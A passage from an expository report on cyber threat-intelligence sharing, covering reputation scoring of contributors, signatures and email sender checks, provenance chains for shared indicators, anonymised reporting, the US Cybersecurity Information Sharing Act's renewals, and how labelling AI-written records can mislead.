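which is highest when *x* equals *q*. A contributor who is right 60 per cent of the time and says so scores 0.76 on average. One who is equally accurate but writes "95" on everything scores 0.64. Honest confidence pays better, so the number starts to carry information even when a model fills it in.

The ISAC would need to check a random sample of each contributor's entries, since attackers won't report on their own. It should also score only indicators that nobody else has reported. Otherwise an account could earn a nearly perfect score by copying well-known hostile addresses and giving each a confidence of 99, then use that record to plant an address of its own.

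Each company can keep its own ranking of sources. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, says a system can be Sybil-proof only if each member can calculate reputations from its own point of view. In EigenTrust's terms, each company would choose its own *p* and give weight to partners it has worked with. An attacker would then have to win over different partners for each target. Large banks could easily choose their own *p*. A small clinic that knows nobody in the sector would have to borrow the ISAC's list, and any mistake in that list would affect everyone who relied on it.

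## Proving where a record came from

Rating the suppliers of indicators is useful only if each indicator comes from the supplier it names. An attacker who can post under a trusted bank's name doesn't need to build a reputation. Digital signatures make this impersonation hard, but people often infer more from a valid signature than it proves.

### What a signature shows

To sign a record, a bank creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software hashes the record and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that signature against the record. If someone changes one character of the record, the hash changes and the check fails.

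A valid signature shows that the bank issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the record is true, because the calculation is the same for a harmless address as for a hostile one. The XZ Utils releases that contained the back door had valid signatures, since the person who planted it was a maintainer with the right to sign. A signature on the Dutch government's SQLite advisory would also have been valid, although the flaw it described did not exist.

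A signature alone doesn't prove who issued a record. Somebody has to establish that the public key belongs to the bank, and a thief who copies the private key can sign as the bank until the bank notices and revokes the key. If nobody has checked who owns a key, its signatures show only that the same key signed several records, but people can still use those records to build a track record for the key.

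### What sender checks did for email

Email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now let the receiving server check the domain, for example when a message lists bank.example as its sender.

1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the bank publishes a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail. The list sits in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names. The receiving server compares it with the address of the machine that delivered the message.
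2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the bank's server signs the message. The receiving server fetches the bank's public key from the DNS and checks the signature.
3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): SPF checks a return address that readers rarely see, and a DKIM signature can belong to any domain. DMARC therefore requires at least one successful check to match the domain in the "From" line. The bank also publishes what it wants receivers to do with failures: deliver them, treat them as spam or refuse them.

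The industry group MAAWG explains that SPF often fails when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding server's address isn't on the original sender's list of authorized addresses. A DKIM signature survives forwarding if the forwarder doesn't change the message, but a mailing list that adds a footer breaks it.

Large companies adopted such checks early. Datamation's *Sender ID, DomainKeys Are Hammering Spam* (2006) reported that 75 per cent of Fortune 100 companies used Sender ID, a close relative of SPF, and 45 per cent signed mail with DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM. Smaller sites were slower. Two earlier surveys cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records for 47 and 54 per cent of the million most popular websites. Gmail checks all three standards, according to the communications company Twilio, and since February 2024 it has required a DMARC policy from anyone who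 sends its users more than 5,000 messages a day. Gmail accepts a policy under which receivers take no action on failures, so adoption figures overstate protection.

A column in the trade magazine eWeek described reports that large numbers of spammers were publishing SPF and DomainKeys records too, and argued that this helped receivers. Once a spammer proves that he owns a domain, receivers can attach a bad reputation to it. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes a provider that did so, using SPF and DomainKeys to establish the sending domain and a simple formula to classify it as spammy or not.

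A domain costs about ten dollars, which a spammer has to earn back before receivers block it. At the Storm network's earnings per message from pharmacy spam, that would take about 1.3 million messages. If receivers accept only 100,000 messages from an unknown domain before judging it, the spammer earns 78 cents.

The same calculation favours the attacker in vulnerability reporting. The bulk submitter in the earlier example earned $18.43 per report, so one report would cover the cost of a new domain. Someone who plants a false indicator may also need only one report. Recipients should therefore trust an authenticated stranger no more than any other stranger.

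### What receivers of threat intelligence can check

| Mechanism | What a receiver can verify | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| Producer field in STIX | Nothing, since anyone can fill it in | In use, but optional |
| Login to a TAXII server | Which server sent the data | In use |
| Creator organisation in MISP | Which organisation the sending server names | In use |
| Signed events in MISP | Who signed the event, and that nobody altered it | Available, but optional |
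| Signed CSAF advisories | Which supplier issued the advisory, and that nobody altered it | Some large suppliers and agencies |
| Sigstore | Which account or build system signed a file | Software packages, rarely intelligence |
| Chain of signed records | Every step from the first observer | Proposals and experiments |

A STIX indicator can refer to a separate object that describes its producer, but STIX has no standard signature to tie an object to its named producer. An indicator can also refer to markings, as OASIS's *Using Marking Definitions* explains. Some markings use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels set how widely recipients may share an item, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, a 2021 study, one expert called STIX and TAXII "a little light" on where information comes from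 and how people assess it.

The STIX specification provides a way to track a record's origins. Anyone changing another producer's object has to issue a new one, and should link it to the original with a "derived-from" relationship. But OASIS notes that following such recommendations is usually voluntary, so a sharing group has to enforce them itself. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about six million distinct STIX objects from ten public sources. Malware signatures and web addresses made up more than 90 per cent of them, and producers left many of the standard's features unused.

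TAXII runs over an encrypted web connection, so a subscriber knows which server it has reached, but not who supplied the data. MISP stores the creator's name and a unique identifier with each event and passes both along. A receiver still has to trust every server on the route, because an operator could enter an event under another organisation's name. MISP's optional signatures reduce this risk, but figures on how many communities use them are hard to find.

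CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) is a machine-readable format for security advisories. Its "trusted provider" level requires a signature for every advisory. Red Hat and Siemens publish in the format. A supplier can also use it to state that a product is not affected, so a signed denial from a project like SQLite could reach scanners in the same form as the alert it disputes.

Sigstore, a signing service for software, lets developers sign files without having to guard a key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The developer's software then signs the file and records the signature in a public, append-only log. A vulnerability database could sign advisories the same way, but a four-day-old GitHub account could also produce a valid signature, so the signature alone wouldn't show that the signer is trustworthy.

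Much threat intelligence has none of these fields. According to *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026), ordinary prose reports dominate. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 69 per cent of intelligence teams relied on news and media.

### One address and three re-sharers

Suppose the bank in the opening example shares the suspicious address, which then passes through an ISAC, a commercial vendor and a free public list.

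| Holder | Named creator | Date on the record | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The bank | 3 March | Log extract and malware sample |
| ISAC | The ISAC | 4 March | A one-line summary |
| Vendor | The vendor | 6 March | The label "control server" |
| Public list | None | 9 March | None |

Each re-sharer had a sensible reason for its changes. The ISAC removed the bank's name at the bank's request, the vendor converted the entry to its own format, and the list publishes only addresses. But a company that subscribes to all three now appears to have three separate reports, the newest dated six days after the observation.

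On 12 March the bank discovers that the address belongs to a backup service. It revokes its indicator, and the ISAC revokes its own copy. The vendor and the public list never had the bank's identifier, so their subscribers keep blocking the backup service.

Identifiers do get lost this way. When Jin and colleagues merged their ten sources, they found the same threat under different identifiers and had to match entries by content.

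If a file's trail survives, it can show which machines ran the file, as it did for the test files that Galloway and colleagues sent to security vendors. Each time a machine ran one of these files, the file dropped a new copy of itself. It also added a random number and a coded description of the machine to the domain name that the copy would contact. The name therefore listed every machine in the chain that led to that copy. The researchers stopped the chain after five generations to prevent endless loops.

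In one case, a vendor ran the original file, and an outside organisation on a German network ran the next two generations. About five days after the submission, the vendor ran a descendant of its original file. Without the trail, that descendant could have looked like a new sample from an independent source. The researchers could build the trail into the domain name because they wrote the file. Real attackers choose their own domains, so defenders have to keep the trail in a record alongside the indicator.

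### A chain of signed records

Suppose each holder writes a record *r* that contains the indicator, what the holder did with it, the time and the next recipient. The holder signs this together with a hash of everything the previous holder sent:

*s*ᵢ = Sign(*r*ᵢ ∥ *H*(*r*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *s*ᵢ₋₁)).

Here *s*ᵢ is the signature of holder *i*, *H* is the hash function and ∥ means "joined to". The bank is the first holder, so it signs only its own record. A subscriber checks the last signature, recomputes the hash of the record before it, and works back to the bank.

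If the vendor changes the bank's date, the bank's signature no longer matches the record. If the vendor removes the ISAC's record, the bank's record still names the ISAC as the next recipient, so the subscriber can tell that a record is missing. The subscriber can also see that all three feeds come from one observation and look up whether the bank has revoked it. A single processor core can check four signatures on each of 100,000 indicators in about a minute.

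A re-sharer can still discard the chain and sign the bare address as its own discovery. If the bank had put a hash of its record in a public log, it could later prove that it had the address first. That would suggest copying, but the vendor might have found the address independently.

An attacker can also create a chain that runs through five invented companies, with a valid signature for each. A chain therefore helps only if the subscriber knows who some of the signers are, much as a trust ranking needs vetted members to start from. *TRACE-CTI* (2026) points out that general formats for recording origins can describe which process produced a claim but don't define how much evidence is enough to accept it.

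The Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) outlines a system of this kind for the whole industry. Each party would sign what it did, a shared ledger would hold the hashes, and encryption would let an owner show selected parts to an auditor. The outline is rough, drew on an AI model's analysis, and does not specify who would govern the system.

The proposal responds to national bans, such as China's reported order in January 2026 to stop using security software from more than a dozen US and Israeli firms. It would let a company judge an indicator by how a vendor produced it instead of by the vendor's country. But the vendor signs its own account of how it produced the indicator, and a government that distrusts the vendor will distrust that account too. The proposal also suggests independent analysis by a domestic laboratory, which would address this problem better, but then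 the laboratory's work would persuade the reader rather than the vendor's signed account.

### Sharing without naming the victim

A complete provenance chain would begin with the name of a company that an intruder has just broken into. Many victims won't share records if they are named, because they fear lawsuits and lost customers, or don't want the attacker to learn that they have noticed the break-in.

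An ISAC can vouch for a bank's report without naming the bank. Its staff know which bank sent the report and can ask to see the logs. They remove the bank's name and issue the report under the ISAC's own signature. Receivers have to take the ISAC's word for the origin, and if two reports mention the same address, they can't tell whether two banks saw it or one bank reported it twice.

The ISAC could label the sources "member A" and "member B" and reassign the labels for each incident. Permanent labels would be more convenient but less safe, because a few years of reports about one region's cash machines would reveal who member A is.

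The ISAC could also attach a hash of the bank's name joined to a secret random number. The bank could later prove to an auditor that it was the source by revealing the number. Without the random number, an outsider could identify the bank by hashing every member's name and seeing which one matched.

Markings such as "amber" work only if recipients respect them. Galloway and colleagues suggest using their method to detect leaks. A group could give each member a copy of a report containing a different harmless domain that the group owns. If an outsider looks up one of those domains, the group knows whose copy got out, though not whether the member leaked it deliberately.

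### Open platforms and vetted groups

*Helping hands* tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, an open platform with more than 4,000 members and the largest volunteer sharing community then known. Despite its size, the coalition mostly collected what industry sources had already published. Domains that members submitted often failed to reach its blocklist because the automated quality check, which relied on VirusTotal, set a high threshold. That kept false entries rare, but it also favoured domains that antivirus companies already knew about, where defenders needed volunteers least.

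Few of the services connected with STIX are public sources of data. Jin and colleagues started with 84 such services. Of these, 23 were inaccessible, 19 were closed or charged a fee, and 32 used STIX without publishing any data, which left ten. In *Sharing Is Caring*, Jesus, Bains and Chang likewise describe feed production as small in scale, secretive and nearly always commercial.

The public sources listed web addresses much faster than file hashes. About 72 per cent of the web addresses appeared there on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal. The first sample of Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras and routers, took 43 days to appear in the faster of the two sources that listed it, and the first sample of the WannaCry ransomware took 96. Later variants of Mirai took 10 to 30 days on average to appear, and variants of WannaCry took 30 to 50.

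Incorrect values appeared in 19 per cent of the public data on attackers. A comparable figure for vetted groups is hard to obtain because outsiders can't collect their data. Geras and Schreck (2024), in *The “Big Beast to Tackle”*, interviewed 25 experts about the quality of shared intelligence and found that many organisations struggle to assess it systematically. Vetting a group's members doesn't check the data they send, and a mistake from a trusted member may spread further because fewer people question it.

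Vetted groups have a clearer advantage in evidence. A member who knows a colleague at another bank can ask for the log extract that the public version of a report left out. These requests take time, which organisations seldom count (Chi, 2024, *Sharing, Compared*), so they suit a few serious reports better than thousands of addresses. Public lists are a reasonable source for short-lived web addresses, where speed matters most and a mistaken narrow block does little harm.

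### The US law that protects companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects US companies that exchange threat information with one another and with the government. Its main protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), are that companies following its rules are shielded from liability for sharing and from antitrust claims, and that freedom-of-information requests can't force the release of what they share. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. Sharing also doesn't waive legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

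The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). It lapsed again after 30 January 2026, until the president signed a renewal through September on 3 February (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

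The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, accuses CISA, the agency, of having threatened free speech and wants any long renewal to include limits on it. On 1 November, 35 business groups urged Congress to adopt the House's extension.

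Another lapse of the Act would not end the government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, because the Department of Homeland Security was already building it under other powers before the Act passed. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies might be less willing to share. Those that continued would have more reason to hide their names, and ISACs would then pass on fewer details about where a report came from.

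The Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence, and its protections don't make a shared indicator any more likely to be right.

### Labels for AI-written records

Watermarks and detectors can only partly meet some readers' wish for every record to state whether AI wrote it. The company behind a model could watermark its text with a hidden statistical pattern, but a second model can remove the pattern by rephrasing the text. An indicator such as an IPv4 address has no room for a watermark, because it is a 32-bit number that the attacker's hosting company assigned. A detector would be little help for a queue like curl's, in which all the recent reports have involved AI.

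That leaves the sender to declare it, which can mislead readers badly. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 records, 20 of them planted. AI was involved in 90 per cent of the 980 honest records, and their senders say so, but the people who planted the other 20 declare nothing.

| | Honest | Planted | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI-written | 882 | 0 | 0% |
| No label | 98 | 20 | 17% |

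The planted records all lack the AI-use label, so a reader who prefers unlabelled records would pick the group that contains them. If the platform penalised labelled records, honest senders would stop declaring their use of AI, and readers would soon learn nothing from the label.

A more useful record would include the tool that produced a claim, its version, the text it read, and what a named person checked afterwards. The organisation that runs the tool can fill in most of this automatically and sign it. If a certain version turns out to invent links between attackers and malware, subscribers can find and withdraw everything it produced. They could also see when two feeds had run the same model on the same blog post, and count the result once. *TRACE-CTI* proposes a similar arrangement, in which unsupported claims stay in an audit file and only accepted ones reach the sharing platform.

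The accuracy of these fields depends on the signer's honesty. A bank that lies about its checks risks its reputation with partners who know its key, but a stranger with a new key has no reputation to lose. A detailed account of careful checking from an unknown sender is therefore no reason to trust the record more.
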